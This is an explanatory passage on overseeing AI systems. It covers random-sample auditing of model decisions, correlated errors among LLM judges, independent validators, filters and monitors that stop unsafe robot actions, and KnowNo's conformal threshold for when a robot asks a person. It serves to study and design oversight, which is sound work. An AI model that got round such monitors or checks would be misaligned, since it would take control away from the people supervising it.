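Once people stop checking a model's output, they can no longer learn how reliable it is. Samani and Atkeson therefore recommend continuing to check a random sample. Suppose a town's system makes 500 small decisions a week, of which about 2% are wrong, and a clerk checks 50 at random. On average, the clerk will find one error a week. If the town investigates whenever the clerk finds four or more, about 2% of weeks will produce a false alarm. If the error rate rises to 10%, the first week's sample has a 75% chance of triggering an investigation.

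The sample needs reweighting if the clerk checks a larger share of some kinds of decisions than of others. Say the clerk checks all 100 large decisions and finds ten errors, then checks 100 of the 1,000 small decisions and finds one. That one error represents about ten among all the small decisions, so the estimate is 20 errors in 1,100 decisions, or 1.8%. Dividing the 11 errors found by the 200 decisions checked would give 5.5%, about three times as much.

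The same principle applies to a model that the system has stopped using. If the model never gets another case, nobody will notice if it improves. Sending it a few cases whose results don't affect any decision takes few resources.

After a model update, the old error rates may no longer hold, so the developers should rerun the reference cases on the new version. They should compare the results case by case, since the total number of errors can stay the same while the errors move to cases where they do more harm. They should also record what else changed. Samani and Atkeson mention a system of language-model agents for 3D printing whose developers moved it to a new printer. The documentation given to the agents changed at the same time, which makes it hard to tell what caused any difference in performance.

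A system can prepare for unannounced changes by giving old results less weight, for example by multiplying the weight of every earlier result by 0.9 each week. A ten-week-old result then counts about a third as much as a new one. The estimate follows changes faster but becomes noisier, because it depends on fewer results.

### When several models agree and are wrong

Checking a model's answer with another model is cheap, but it helps only if the two make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

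*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, both will accept 0.5% of false claims when their errors are independent, and about 2.5% when their errors have a correlation of 0.3. At worst, both will accept 5%, because the less accurate model catches none of the false claims that the more accurate one misses.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. More accurate models tended to share more errors, even when they came from different companies. A model used as a judge overrated models weaker than itself because it marked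 their shared mistakes as correct.

Choosing models from different families may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the verdicts of 15 open models from their internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9%, compared with 9.8% within them). With another type, this share was slightly higher across families. The models' individual error rates mattered at least as much as the correlation between their errors.

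Adding more judges has a similar limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *φ*, they are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent votes. On the main set of 1,000 pairs, *φ* was 0.391, which makes nine judges worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than 2.6. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together. Weighting the judges by accuracy made little difference.

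Some of these errors may be reasonable readings, because the reference was the majority view of 100 people and many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous. Kohli found that differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall. Still, questions with clear answers would better test how reliably unanimity indicates a correct answer.

Shared failures also limit any system that picks one of several models' answers. If all the models are wrong on a share *β* of the questions, such a system can answer at most a share 1 − *β* correctly. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 got the same 17 problems wrong, which puts the limit at 94.8%. Some of the 17 may have faulty reference answers, or the marking program may have failed to recognise correct answers, so the true limit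 could be higher.

A model's agreement with itself is also weak evidence that an answer is right, because repeating a question mainly tests how stable the answer is, and a model can repeat the same misconception each time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed tests in which models answered each question 50 times. On difficult science questions, when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an older model, and agreement was somewhat more informative for other models and for competition mathematics.

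Disagreement between models is more useful than agreement, because at least one of two conflicting answers must be wrong. Asking about opposite claims can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. If two models both accept "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72", they share an error. The check misses the error if both models accept only the false claim. To learn how far to trust agreement on a particular task, developers need to run all the models on the same cases with known answers and count the errors they share.

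### Errors to average and errors to block

Averaging estimates works when their errors are moderate, independent and equally likely to be high or low. If ten independent cost estimates are each typically off by $10,000, their average is typically off by about $3,200. But one very large error can spoil the result. The average of $48,000, $50,000, $52,000 and $500,000 is $162,500, while the median is $51,000, so a method that limits the influence of extreme values is safer.

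Other errors do harm the first time they happen. A robot that puts a metal bowl in a microwave can start a fire. At an error rate of one in a thousand, a system that acts 1,000 times a day will make such a mistake about once a day. Weighting the model by its past record can't rule this out, so an independent check has to stop dangerous actions, however good that record is.

Samani and Atkeson describe checks at three stages. A validator such as VAL examines a plan before anyone uses it. A filter changes an unsafe command as the robot carries it out, for example by slowing the robot. A monitor tracks the action in progress and hands control to a simple backup before the system reaches a dangerous state. Each check covers only some dangers, so a budget check won't detect that a plan closes both bridges at once. The monitor also has to act early enough for the backup to work.

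### A calibrated threshold for asking a person

Sometimes no program can check the answer. If someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls, the right choice depends on what the person meant. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system that decides when the robot should ask. The language model writes four possible actions, and the program adds "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a probability to each of the five options.

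These probabilities may be badly calibrated, so KnowNo sets its threshold with conformal prediction. People label the correct action in *N* example situations. Each example's score is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct action. To allow an error rate of *ε*, KnowNo sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up. If that score is *q*, KnowNo keeps every action with a probability of at least 1 − *q*. It carries out the action if only one remains and otherwise asks the person to choose.

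With 99 examples and an allowed error rate of 10%, the threshold comes from the score at position 100 × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.8, an option needs a probability of at least 0.2 to remain. When the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30, both remain and the robot asks. When it gives the plastic bowl 0.85, only that bowl remains and the robot goes ahead.

The method works because the score of a new situation from the same source as the 99 examples is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th example score, in which case the correct action is among those KnowNo keeps. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but a poor model leads to more questions.

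This basic guarantee holds on average across the sets of examples people might have collected. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and a slightly stricter threshold so that the guarantee would hold for at least 99% of such sets.

In one test, a robot in an office kitchen had a target of choosing the right action at least 85% of the time. It did so 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of cases. With GPT-3.5, a weaker language model, it also chose correctly 87% of the time but had to ask in 86% of cases. Without help, the original model chose correctly 62% of the time. A later system, *CoFineLLM* (2025), trains the language model to narrow its choice to fewer possible actions, so that the robot asks less often.

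The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- New situations come from the same source as the examples. A threshold set in one kitchen may fail in another, and a new language model needs a new threshold.
- The person answers correctly when asked.
- The text given to the model describes the relevant objects correctly.
- The robot can carry out the chosen action.

The last assumption failed in the kitchen test. The robot chose correctly 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks.

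The guarantee is also an average over all situations. A robot could be right nearly every time about cups and wrong half the time about bowls, and still meet its overall target. The method doesn't account for how much harm an error would do. A 15% error rate may be acceptable for sorting toys, but one of those errors could be putting the metal bowl in the microwave. Preventing that requires a separate rule against heating metal, enforced by a program that the language model can't override.
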